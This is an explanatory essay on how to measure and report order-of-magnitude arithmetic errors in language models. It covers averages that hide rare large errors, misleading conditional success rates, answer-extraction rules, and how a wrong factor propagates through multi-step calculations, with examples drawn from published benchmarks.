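Suppose a model answers 100 questions. In 96 cases it is off by 1 percent, and in the other four its answer is ten times too large, a relative error of 900 percent. The mean is

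(96 × 1% + 4 × 900%) / 100 = 37%.

The mean error is 37 percent, but no answer in the set is off by close to that amount. A second model that answered every question 37 percent too high would have the same mean error without making a single order-of-magnitude error. The median and the trimmed mean are both 1 percent, the same as they would be without the four bad answers.

The table varies the number and type of bad answers. All the remaining answers are off by 1 percent.

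| Bad answers among the 100 | Mean | Mean capped at 100% | Mean trimmed by 5% at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 ten times too small | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 ten times too large | 37% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 a thousand times too large | 3,997% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 ten times too large | 55% | 6.9% | 11% | 1% |
| 50 ten times too large | 450.5% | 50.5% | 450.5% | 450.5% |

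When the four answers are too small instead of too large, the mean relative error falls from 37 to 4.6 percent, because an underestimate has a much smaller relative error than an overestimate by the same factor. A reader could easily mistake 4.6 percent for small errors across all the answers.

The trimmed mean stays at 1 percent for up to five bad answers. With six, trimming removes five and leaves one, so the trimmed mean rises to (89 × 1% + 900%) / 90, or about 11 percent. One additional mistake can therefore make a model look eleven times worse.

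The capped mean works best here. Each bad answer adds about one percentage point whether it is too large or too small, so the result is close to a count of failures. This is true only if the cap is low. A cap of 10, or 1,000 percent, like the one Yuan and colleagues used, would leave all four 900 percent errors unchanged and the mean at 37 percent. Even with a low cap, a result of 5 percent could come from about five bad answers or from 100 answers each off by 5 percent.

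The choice of average can also decide which of two models looks better. The model with four answers ten times too large has a median and trimmed mean error of 1 percent, so it looks better on those measures than a model that is off by 2 percent every time. It looks worse on the mean and the capped mean.

Log ratios don't solve the problem if the tester averages them too. Two answers with a log ratio of +1 and two with −1 have a mean of 0, the same as four perfect answers. Trimming hides more errors than it does with relative error, because log ratios put answers that are too small at one end of the ranking and answers that are too large at the other, and trimming removes both ends. Trimming five answers from each end of a set of 100 could remove up to ten power-of-ten errors.

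### A real test with two groups of errors

Loeber's *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* describes a case where an average hid two separate groups of answers. Loeber asked GPT-4 to add lists of 2 to 24 whole numbers, all between 812,300 and 812,400. Ecosyste.ms' *Experiments with OpenAI arithmetic operators* (2024) dates the test code to February 2024.

On average the answers were fairly close to the true sums. But Loeber found that individual answers for lists of 24 numbers were off by either about 0.20 percent or about −16.67 percent. If half the answers had fallen into each group, the average would have been about 8 percent too low, although no answer was off by that amount. If the groups had been unequal, the median would have come from the larger one.

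The second figure suggests that the low answers left out four of the 24 numbers, because 16.67 percent is 4/24. The numbers in each list were nearly equal, so omitting any four would lower the sum by almost exactly that much. The true sums were around 19.5 million, and the low answers must have been around 16.2 million, which is the sum of 20 such numbers.

Omission can't explain the other group, because leaving out one number would change the sum by about 4.2 percent. Loeber suggests that GPT-4 handled these prompts in two ways. The idea that it skipped four numbers is only an inference from the size of the error.

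Loeber tested whether GPT-4 leaves out factors when it multiplies, by asking it for products of prime numbers. If the model had skipped one prime, its answer would still be divisible by the others. The wrong answers contained no more of the question's primes as factors than chance would produce, and they were often far off. For 11 × 13 × 19 × 43 × 47, GPT-4 answered 203,679,161, about 37 times the correct product of 5,491,057.

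Neither group of sums contains order-of-magnitude errors, but separating the groups still matters because they may need different remedies. A model that loses track of a long list may do better if it adds the numbers in steps. When Loeber had GPT-4 add a list of 24 numbers two at a time, it got the sum right.

In a further test by Loeber, with larger numbers, trimming would remove an order-of-magnitude error. GPT-4 got 70 percent of the sums right and six wrong, which implies 20 sums. One wrong answer was off by four, four had a thousands digit that was one too low, and one had an extra digit, which would make it about ten times too large. Trimming 5 percent of the 20 answers from each end would discard one from the top, the answer with the extra digit.

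Loeber then set GPT-4 to choose the most likely token each time and gave it a more forceful prompt. It got 97.5 percent of 400 sums right. Trimming by 5 percent at each end would discard all ten wrong answers, so the trimmed mean would be zero. In a later survey, *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic*, Loeber describes the failures on large sums as almost always one misplaced digit, usually in the thousands place. That describes the typical error well but, like a median, leaves out the extra digit.

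### The case for trimming

Some extreme values come from the grading program rather than the model's arithmetic. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that two small models, trained to predict numbers from computer code, often wrote units, other text or malformed scientific notation instead of a plain number. A program that takes the last number in an output could record a correct answer of "1.2 × 10^6" as 6, which is 200,000 times too small. The paper's method collects 128 outputs for each input and takes the median of the values it can read, so a few misread outputs have little effect.

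A single genuine output can also dominate a mean. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) points out that a model writing numbers as text can, with a tiny probability, produce an arbitrarily large number, even if the true values have a fixed upper limit.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OmniPred*, measured the benefit of a more robust average. They trained a small language model to predict experimental results, such as a machine-learning system's accuracy with certain settings. The model writes each prediction as a sign, digits and a power of ten, so 72.5 becomes +, 7, 2, 5 and 10⁻¹. A single wrong token at the end can turn 72.5 into 725 or 7,250. Song and colleagues found that extreme predictions usually came from a wrong power of ten or a wrong leading digit.

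One study drew 64 predictions for each question and combined them using either the median or the mean. On a large collection of real experiments, the median's average error was 0.15 of the range of true values, while the mean's was 0.23. The mean did worse because a single extreme prediction can shift it substantially. If 63 predictions are 72.5 and one is 7,250, the median is 72.5 but the mean is about 185. On a set of artificial problems that the model had almost mastered, the median and mean did equally well.

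*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with programs that learn to play video games. On a scale where a typical human scores 1, two of the programs scored above 50 on a single game, which inflated their mean over 55 games. The median has the opposite weakness, since it would not change if the scores on nearly half the games were zero. The paper recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest 25 percent of scores and needs fewer repetitions than the median to detect a real difference between two programs.

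### Why the extremes matter here

These are good arguments for trimming, but they apply to tasks other than measuring how often a model makes order-of-magnitude errors. Song and colleagues take the median of many predictions for one question to get a better answer. Taking a median over many different questions doesn't improve any of the answers. Someone who asks a question once and gets a number ten times too large doesn't have 63 other predictions to correct it.

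The extreme scores in the video games were unusually good results, so trimming them stopped a program from getting too much credit for one game. In an arithmetic test, the extreme errors are the worst failures, and trimming hides them. An interquartile mean would stay at 1 percent even if 25 of the 100 answers in the earlier example were ten times too large.

The failures may also matter more to the user than the typical answer does. Suppose the 100 answers are invoice amounts that should each be $1,000, and the 96 good ones are all 1 percent too high. The invoices should total $100,000, but they total $136,960, or 37 percent too much. The mean percentage error here equals the percentage error in the total, even though it doesn't describe any single invoice.

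Trimming is a poor way to deal with misread outputs because it also discards the model's own errors. It is better to read the replies with the largest errors one by one, correct any that the program misread, and count unreadable replies separately.

Extreme values can be a warning sign even when discarding them gives a better answer. Song and colleagues found that widely spread predictions tended to have larger errors. On the real experiments, the correlation between spread and error was a little over 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

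### Counting failures as well as averaging them

A capped mean is much more informative when reported with a count of the answers that reached the cap. *Context is Key* (2024) reports both. In this benchmark, models forecast a series of numbers from past values and a written description. A forecast scores about 5 if it misses by five times the range of the true values, and any score above 5 counts as 5.

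GPT-4o was one of the two best models on a typical task, but 5 of its 355 forecasts reached the cap. When all forecasts are weighted equally, those five account for more than a quarter of its average error. In the benchmark's own weighted average, GPT-4o fell slightly behind Mixtral-8x7B, which did worse on most tasks but never reached the cap. One of the five failures came with a description that contained scientific notation, though this may not have been the cause.

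For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, counting the forecasts that reached the cap changes how we interpret the result. Its average error was 0.258 without the descriptions and 0.343 with them, so the descriptions seemed to make its forecasts worse. But seven forecasts reached the cap with the descriptions, and none did without them. Leaving out those seven lowers the average with descriptions to about 0.249, so the descriptions barely affected the typical forecast but caused a few very large errors.

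### A better way to report errors

A histogram of log ratios shows how many answers fall in each narrow range of the scale. For the 100 answers, four of which are ten times too large, it has a tall bar at 0 and a short one at +1, with nothing in between. The gap shows that the four are a separate kind of failure, not the worst cases of a general inaccuracy. If they were ten times too small, the short bar would be at −1.

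The ranges need to be narrow enough to separate the groups. Loeber's two groups of sums have log ratios of about +0.001 and −0.079, so ranges half a unit wide could put them in the same bar. In a large test, a bar of four answers is nearly invisible next to one of several thousand unless the chart prints the counts or uses a logarithmic vertical axis.

A tester can give the same information in one sentence by reporting the shares of answers that are off by at least a factor of 2, 10 and 1,000. This follows Agarwal and colleagues, who recommend plotting the share of results beyond every threshold. One extreme result out of 100 can move that curve by at most one percentage point. In the 100-answer example, the shares are 4, 4 and 0 percent. If the four answers were a thousand times too large, all three shares would be 4 percent, while the median and trimmed mean would still be 1 percent. Reporting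 separate shares for answers that are too large and too small also shows the direction of the errors.

The cutoffs should be slightly lower than the round numbers. ChatGPT answered 1,123,162 when the correct answer was 112,362. Its answer has one extra digit but is only 9.996 times the correct value, so a cutoff of 10 would miss it. Cutoffs of 9 and 900 would catch such answers.

A reported failure rate of zero should come with an upper bound, because a test can miss rare failures. If a model fails at a rate *p* and its failures are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 percent, a test of 300 questions would show no failures about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. If a model has no failures on 300 questions, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1 percent.

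If none of *n* answers fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, and ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The rate is also uncertain when some answers fail, since four failures in 100 answers are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 10 percent.

The bound assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. In *Context is Key*, Llama 3.1 405B had no forecasts at the cap when it used the descriptions, so the bound is 3/355, or 0.8 percent. But the 355 forecasts come from 71 tasks, with five similar versions of each. If the versions of a task tend to succeed or fail together, the bound could be as high as 3/71, or about 4 percent.

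The bound also applies only to the kinds of question in the test. Mistral Small 4 made no power-of-ten errors on Atta-Duncan's 200 questions about combined volumes, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on its rate of such errors, but it made them on more than half of the questions about repeated lengths.

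## When do conditional success rates mislead?

A conditional success rate is the share of right answers among only the cases that meet some condition, such as giving a readable number, while the overall success rate is the share among all cases attempted. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions, gives a readable number for 700 and gets 630 right. Its conditional success rate is 630/700, or 90 percent, and its overall rate is 630/1,000, or 63 percent. Both are correct, but reporting "90 percent accuracy" without a denominator hides the 300 questions for which the model gave no readable number.

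The overall rate equals the conditional rate multiplied by the share of cases that meet the condition, here 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If that share is unknown, a conditional rate of 90 percent is compatible with any overall rate from 0 to 90 percent.

A conditional rate can also favor the worse of two models. Suppose a second model gives a readable number for all 1,000 questions and gets 840 right. Its rate of 84 percent is lower than the first model's 90 percent, although it answered 210 more questions correctly. This can happen if the first model finishes only the easier questions. Comparing the models on the 700 questions that both answered would be fairer. If the second model also got 630 of those right, the two are equally accurate on those questions and differ only on the other 300.

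### Shares of errors

A condition can also make failures look more common than they are. If a model gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, 4 of them by a factor of ten, these large errors make up 40 percent of its wrong answers but 0.4 percent of all its answers. Another model might get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, 10 of them by a factor of ten. Large errors are then only 10 percent of its wrong answers, but they occur in 1 percent of all its answers, two and a half times the first model's rate.

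The share of errors that are large can even rise as a model improves. If the first model stopped making five of its six smaller errors, its four large ones would rise from 40 to 80 percent of its errors without becoming more frequent. These shares are also imprecise when there are few errors; for 4 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent.

Bie and colleagues found that misalignment or a close carry explained 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition errors, but that figure also doesn't measure how often the model was wrong.

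### Readable answers

Most often, a conditional success rate counts only the replies in which the grading program can find an answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 openly available models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They recorded how often a program failed to find the answer, then had another language model judge whether the reply was right regardless of its format. On the GSM8K word problems, this judge agreed with human graders 99.1 percent of the time.

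The table shows four of the models on GSM8K. The last column divides the accuracy lost by the share of unreadable replies.

| Model | Unreadable replies | Accuracy lost to them | Unreadable replies that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 25.4% | 24.2 points | 95% |
| Falcon-3 1B | 59.9% | 31.1 points | 52% |
| Llama-3 1B | 28.1% | 8.7 points | 31% |
| SmolLM 135M | 40.6% | 0.6 points | 1% |

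No single rule for unreadable replies works well for all four models. Counting them as wrong gives a nearly exact score for SmolLM 135M, but it lowers Llama-3 70B's score by about 24 percentage points and its ranking by 18 places. Dropping them gives Llama-3 70B a much fairer score but inflates SmolLM 135M's, because the dropped replies are mostly wrong answers.

The right choice also depends on how the answers will be used. A badly formatted reply is a failure for software that expects a number in a fixed place, but a person can usually still find the answer in it.

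The share of readable replies can change with the prompt. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of classification tasks, varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The original grading program could not read 19.5 percent of replies with no examples and 76 percent with five. For Llama 3.3 70B, the unreadable replies lowered the score by about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the genuine decline of 0.27.

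*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which tests models on compressed language, found that some apparent improvements came partly from more replies being readable. On one set of science questions, the share of readable replies from Gemma-4-E4B rose 38.7 percentage points from 49.2 percent when the replies became shorter. Since unreadable replies counted as wrong, the score could rise even if the answers didn't improve. The paper therefore withholds such comparisons if fewer than 95 percent of the original replies were readable.

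### When "readable" means "close to correct"

A conditional success rate is especially misleading if its condition depends on the answer being right. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on basic arithmetic with a program that checks each number before accepting it as the model's answer. For division, the number must lie within a tolerance of the true result. An answer ten times too large would fail this check, so the program would treat the reply as having no answer.

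The paper says it excludes unreadable replies from accuracy, so a model with 90 correct divisions and 10 that were ten times too large would score 90 out of 90. In the paper's outline of the program, however, every reply counts toward the total, which would give 90 out of 100. A reader can't tell which denominator the published scores use.

For sums and products, the program rejects any number that already appears in the question, to avoid mistaking a copied input for an answer. This could also hide a dropped zero. If the question is 10 × 120 and the model answers 120 instead of 1,200, the program discards the answer.

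In a manual check of 500 replies, the program failed on only 1.3 percent. The causes were contradictory answers, answers buried in very long text and endless repetition. Srivastava and colleagues argue for excluding these replies because they are genuine failures of the model, but that is a better reason to count them as wrong.

### How the program finds the answer

The rule for finding an answer is a hidden condition, because it decides which replies count and which number in each reply the program grades. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, graded the same 1,119 replies to GSM8K questions in two ways. A strict rule required the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number, and a lenient rule took the last number in the reply. The strict rule found no answer in 266 replies. Their figures give three success rates for one set of replies:

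| Rule | Right | Replies counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, all replies | 676 | 1,119 | 60.4% |
| Strict, readable replies only | 676 | 853 | 79.2% |
| Last number, all replies | 875 | 1,119 | 78.2% |

The choice of rule also changed Lu and colleagues' comparison of two methods for compressing the data that a model stores about earlier text. One method beat the other by 3.3 percentage points under the strict rule, but they differed by only two answers out of 1,119 under the lenient rule. Much of the apparent advantage therefore depended on how the replies presented their answers. The lenient rule isn't necessarily more accurate, since the last number in a reply may be an intermediate result or unrelated to the answer.

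In another of their tests, the grading program itself got the size of a number wrong. The correct answer was 10 and the model wrote "10%", which the program parsed as 0.1, a hundred times too small.

Some lenient rules can count an order-of-magnitude error as correct. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small models, gives a "loose" GSM8K score that credits a response if the correct answer appears within a longer string. If such a rule compares only characters, it will accept 1200 when the correct answer is 120, because "1200" contains "120". It would always accept an extra zero at the end of a whole number but would usually reject a dropped zero. Bie and colleagues' rule of taking the digits closest to the correct sum is similarly lenient.

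Reporting results for each extraction rule is clearer, because readers can check whether a high score depends on the loosest rule. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a GSM8K answer in four formats in turn, the last of which is the final standalone number in the reply. It reports a separate success rate for each format and says that fewer than 0.1 percent of replies were unreadable.

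### A correct method

Another condition is that the model chose the right method. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) presents GSM-Ranges, a tool for measuring method and arithmetic separately. The tool replaces the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions at six levels of size, but keeps the steps needed to solve each question the same. At level 1 the new numbers have as many digits as the old ones, and at level 6 most lie between 1 million and 10 million.

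When a model's final answer was wrong, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the written solution into computer code without correcting its reasoning. They then ran the code, which does the arithmetic exactly. If the result was right, they counted a non-logical error, meaning a mistake in arithmetic or in copying a number from the question. If it was still wrong, they counted a logical error. The procedure correctly classified 197 of the 200 replies that were checked manually.

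They tested nine models on 5,000 questions per level. The last two columns follow from their error rates:

| Model and level | Logical errors | Non-logical errors | Right answers, of all replies | Right answers, of replies with a correct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, level 1 | 14.5% | 1.9% | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, level 6 | 19.4% | 68.8% | 11.8% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, level 1 | 24.3% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 95.2% |
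| Gemma 2 2B, level 6 | 38.5% | 37.2% | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o, level 1 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, level 6 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 89.5% | 94.5% |

Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy falls from 83.6 to 11.8 percent as the numbers get larger, but its logical-error rate rises by only 5 points, so counting only logical errors would make it look almost unaffected. GPT-4o got about one answer in 20 wrong at level 1, but would look nearly perfect there if only non-logical errors were counted.

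The non-logical count also misses some arithmetic errors, because a reply with a wrong method can contain wrong arithmetic too. In one example, a model adds 9,360,266 and 7,180,820 and gets 16,541,186, which is 100 too high. It then adds a third number that it should have subtracted, so the reply counts only as a logical error.

Classifying an error as logical or non-logical doesn't show its size. Copying 1,337,042 as 13,337,042 is a non-logical error that makes the number about ten times too large. Qwen 2.5 7B made copying errors in 4 of 100 sampled replies at level 6. A model that leaves out one of three quantities makes a logical error, but in one example the result is only 28 percent too low (23,015,861 instead of 31,868,847).

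Shrestha and colleagues also took calculations that models had got wrong in word problems and posed them again without the surrounding problem. At level 2, GPT-4o got half of its 40 failed calculations right this way. The researchers conclude that models do arithmetic better outside word problems, but the test can't establish this because it included only calculations that had already failed, so any success looked like an improvement. A fair comparison would also repeat the calculations that had succeeded, because some of those might fail when posed alone.

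### Correct earlier steps

In a calculation with several steps, a model can do one step correctly and still get the wrong result because of an earlier error. Suppose a running total should be 120 but the model has written 1,200. If it then adds 30 and gets 1,230, the addition is correct, but the total should be 150.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They used two measures. Step accuracy counts an update as right if it follows correctly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy requires every step so far to be right. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but task accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test. A model can therefore have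 a high success rate per step and a low one for the whole task.

The researchers also replaced the models' earlier answers with totals that were either all correct or contained a chosen share of errors. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they made more new mistakes as the share of errors in it increased. A test that supplies correct earlier steps can therefore overestimate how well a model will do when it continues from its own.

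This effect depends on the type of model. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct answers.

### Correct earlier digits

The same problem can arise within a single number. Gambardella and colleagues measured how confidently models wrote the last digit of a product, both on their own and when given all the correct digits before it. In the second case, for 592 × 392 = 232,064, the model received 23206 and had to add the 4.

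When Llama 2-13B multiplied two five-digit numbers, supplying the correct leading digits raised the probability it gave to the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43. For Mistral-7B, the probability rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Each figure is an average over only ten problems.

The rise is surprising because the last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model can internally distinguish correct from incorrect text, and that after writing wrong digits it tends to write more of them.

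Supplying the digits may also help the model write an answer of the right length, so some of the increase may not come from better multiplication. When Llama 2-13B wrote the whole product of 592 × 392 itself, it most often stopped before the sixth digit, but when given the first five digits, it gave most of its probability to the correct 4.

The 0.43 figure measures what the model can do after a correct start, but 0.13 is closer to what a user gets, because users who ask for a product can't supply most of its digits.

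### When to use a conditional rate

A conditional rate is the right measure for locating a fault. At level 6 of GSM-Ranges, Llama 3.2 3B chose a correct method in 80.6 percent of its replies but reached the right answer in only 14.6 percent of those, so its main weakness is carrying out the calculation. Correcting every arithmetic and copying error would raise its overall success rate from 11.8 to 80.6 percent. The same correction would bring Gemma 2 2B to only 61.5 percent, so that model also needs better methods.

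A conditional success rate should come with three counts: the cases attempted, the cases that met the condition, and the cases meeting the condition that were answered correctly. It should also come with the exact rule for deciding which cases met the condition. A share of errors should come with the total number of errors and the total number of answers.

When a tester leaves out unreadable replies, it helps to recalculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about them. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, left out 7.09 percent of replies and found an effect of −0.17 on a standardized scale. Depending on what the missing replies would have been, the effect could be as small as −0.025 or as large as −0.32.

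Such a check can also show that the missing replies matter little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated error rates three ways, counting unreadable judgments as positive, counting them as negative, and leaving them out. For five of its seven models, the choice changed the error rate by less than 2 percentage points.

For the model with 630 right answers, the overall rate is 63 percent if all 300 unreadable replies are wrong and 93 percent if all are right. Reading a random sample of these replies would narrow the range. If 10 of 50 sampled replies contain the right answer, about 60 of the 300 probably do, so the overall rate would be near 69 percent.

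## What happens to a wrong factor in a longer calculation?

An order-of-magnitude error in one step of a calculation can reach the final answer unchanged, or it can grow, shrink or disappear along the way. The outcome depends partly on the arithmetic, which works the same for a model as for a person, and partly on how often models make such errors and whether they detect them.

### How each operation changes the factor

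Multiplying numbers adds their log ratios. If one number is *f* times its true value and another is *g* times its true value, their product is *fg* times its true value, and log₁₀(*fg*) = log₁₀ *f* + log₁₀ *g*. A correct number has a log ratio of 0, so if one factor is ten times too small, the product is also ten times too small, no matter how many correct numbers the model multiplies it by. Division subtracts the divisor's log ratio, so dividing a correct number by one that is ten times too small gives a result ten times too large.

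Raising a wrong value to a power multiplies its log ratio by the exponent. If the radius of a sphere is ten times too large, the calculated surface area is 100 times too large and the volume is 1,000 times too large. Taking a square root halves the log ratio, so an error of a factor of 100 becomes a factor of 10.

This rule covers errors in the base, but an error in the exponent has no fixed effect. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 grows to $1,629 in 10 years and to $131,501 in 100 years, so an extra zero in the number of years makes the result about 81 times too large.

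In a sum, the effect of a wrong term depends on its share of the total. If the term is *f* times its true value and should make up a share *s* of the total, the total is 1 + *s*(*f* − 1) times its true value. An extra zero in a term that should be 1 percent of the total raises the total by 9 percent, and a dropped zero lowers it by 0.9 percent. As long as all the terms are positive, the total is off by a smaller factor than the wrong term.

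Subtraction can magnify a wrong factor, because the difference may be much smaller than either number. If a company has revenue of $1,120,000 and costs of $1,000,000, its profit is $120,000. An extra zero in the revenue gives a profit of $10,200,000, which is 85 times the correct figure. A dropped zero gives a loss of $888,000, and the log ratio is undefined because the wrong and correct results have opposite signs.

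### An electricity bill

Suppose a model estimates the cost of running 10,000 computer chips for 2,000 hours. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The model then adds a fixed cost of $5,000,000 for the building. The table shows what happens if it drops or adds a zero in the first product and does everything else correctly:

| Step | Correct | Zero dropped | Zero added |
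|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 2,000 (chip-hours) | 20,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| × 0.7 (kilowatt-hours) | 14,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 140,000,000 |
| × $0.08 (electricity cost) | $1,120,000 | $112,000 | $11,200,000 |
| + $5,000,000 (total cost) | $6,120,000 | $5,112,000 | $16,200,000 |
| Total divided by correct total | 1 | 0.84 | 2.65 |

After a dropped zero, the electricity cost is still exactly ten times too small, but the total is only 16 percent too low. The total's log ratio is −0.08 instead of −1, and its digits no longer match the correct ones. A test that scores only final answers would record a moderate inaccuracy. With a fixed cost of $20,000,000, the total would be 4.8 percent too low and would pass a 5 percent tolerance.

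The original factor can also reappear in a later step. If someone subtracts the building cost from the total to get the electricity cost, the answer is again ten times too small.

Some questions need only a comparison. If the budget is $7,000,000, the model with the dropped zero correctly answers that the project is affordable, and the model with the added zero gets it wrong.

### Two errors that cancel

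Log ratios add when factors are multiplied, so an error of −1 and an error of +1 cancel. Suppose the model drops a zero in the chip-hours and then misreads the price of $0.08 as $0.80. It calculates 2,000,000 × 0.7 × $0.80 = $1,120,000, which is the correct answer, so it gets full marks under exact match.

A model sometimes reaches the right answer after making a mistake. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) checked the individual steps of multiplications that models had written out. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training examples, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the working. The researchers suspect the model had memorized many of the products, so the figure isn't evidence that power-of-ten errors often cancel.

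### The chance of at least one error

If a model makes an order-of-magnitude error in a fraction *p* of its steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.2 percent, the chance is 2 percent for 10 steps, 9.5 percent for 50 and 33 percent for 200, and it passes 50 percent at 347 steps.

Errors that cancel each other barely change these figures. In a chain of 50 multiplications, the chance of exactly two errors is about 0.45 percent. If each error is equally likely to be a factor of ten up or down, half of those pairs cancel, so about one calculation in 450 has two errors and still gives the right answer.

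Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level. If a model gets 99 percent of steps right, its chance of a flawless calculation falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, this takes 693 steps. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore allows a task about ten times as long at the same success rate.

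The 0.2 percent rate is only an example, but it is close to some measured rates. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest sum that leading models of 2025 could complete in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. Each step meant looking up a number and adding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If their errors were independent, these lengths correspond to error rates of about 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 percent per step. These rates include errors of every size, so the rates for factor-of-ten errors must be lower.

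The medical physics test *MedPhysBench* provides a more direct figure. Its four best models gave nine answers that the grading program marked wrong, and five of those contained a real mistake. Three of these mistakes were decimal slips that made a radiation dose wrong by a factor of ten. Those three slips affected between 0.12 and 0.17 percent of the four models' answers, depending on how many of the models took the shorter version of the test. Most of these calculations had several steps, so the rate per step was lower.

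### Must long calculations fail?

Dziri and colleagues used the same kind of formula to argue that language models may be inherently limited on long calculations. In one version of the argument, a model applies a function again and again, each time to its previous result. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let *c* be the chance that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. If *s* is the chance that the current value is right, the chance after the next step is at most

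(1 − ε)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*).

Over many steps, this limits the success rate to *c* / (*c* + ε). If *c* is much smaller than ε, the model almost always fails. Dziri and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that *c* is that small, because a wrong input seldom leads to the right output by luck.

The argument is weaker for a model that can notice a mistake and go back, because its success rate then depends on how often it recovers. With ε at 0.2 percent and no recovery, the success rate falls toward zero as the calculation gets longer. If the model repaired a fifth of its wrong values at each step, the success rate would level off at 99 percent.

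*Faith and Fate* tested models from 2023. GPT-4 got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right, and most wrong steps were correct calculations on values that were already wrong. In Mohsenvand's 2026 test, three leading models made no mistakes even on products of 20-digit numbers. The formula may still hold for longer tasks, but the length at which failure becomes likely is now much greater.

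Dziri and colleagues also point out that repeated steps can make an error grow without limit. This is true of the absolute error, but the log ratio may hardly change. Suppose each step doubles a number and adds 3, and the model starts from 11 instead of 10. After ten steps it has 14,333 instead of 13,309. The absolute error has grown from 1 to 1,024, but it has fallen from 10 percent of the true value to 7.7 percent.

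### Are the errors independent?

Carry errors in long additions seem to be roughly independent, but many other errors are not. The effect on the 9.5 percent depends on how the errors cluster.

Suppose 1 calculation in 50 has errors in a tenth of its steps and the other 49 have none. The average error rate is still 0.2 percent per step, but only 2 percent of 50-step calculations contain any errors, and those contain about five each.

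Errors can also fall on the same step every time, which leaves fewer answers right than independent errors would. In *MedPhysBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated how long a radiation beam should run for 20 similar treatments, and it left out the same correction in 19 of them. These calculations have 11 steps on average, so 19 omissions make an average error rate of about 9 percent per step. Independent errors at that rate would leave 37 percent of the answers right, but at most one of the 20 could be right here. The omission changes the result by only a few percent, but a misread unit could recur in the same way.

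In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that the independence formula did not fit well on long, repetitive tasks. They propose that small errors build up inside the model as it weighs earlier tokens, and that it writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. A small error in processing an early token can affect every later step, so the errors are correlated.

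Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, *r*, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For a task of length *c* (a different *c* from the one above), the accuracy is

γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. This is the probability that the squares of *q* random numbers from a standard bell curve add up to less than *q*/(*rc*²). When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). The table uses that case with *r* = 0.0001 and compares it with independent errors at 0.46 percent per step, a rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100:

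| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays close to perfect for a while and then drops quickly. A perfect record on 25-step problems would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on 100-step problems.

Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on. The formula fitted most of the results well, but it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. When the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method, the same model's results did fit. They suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for problems of different lengths.

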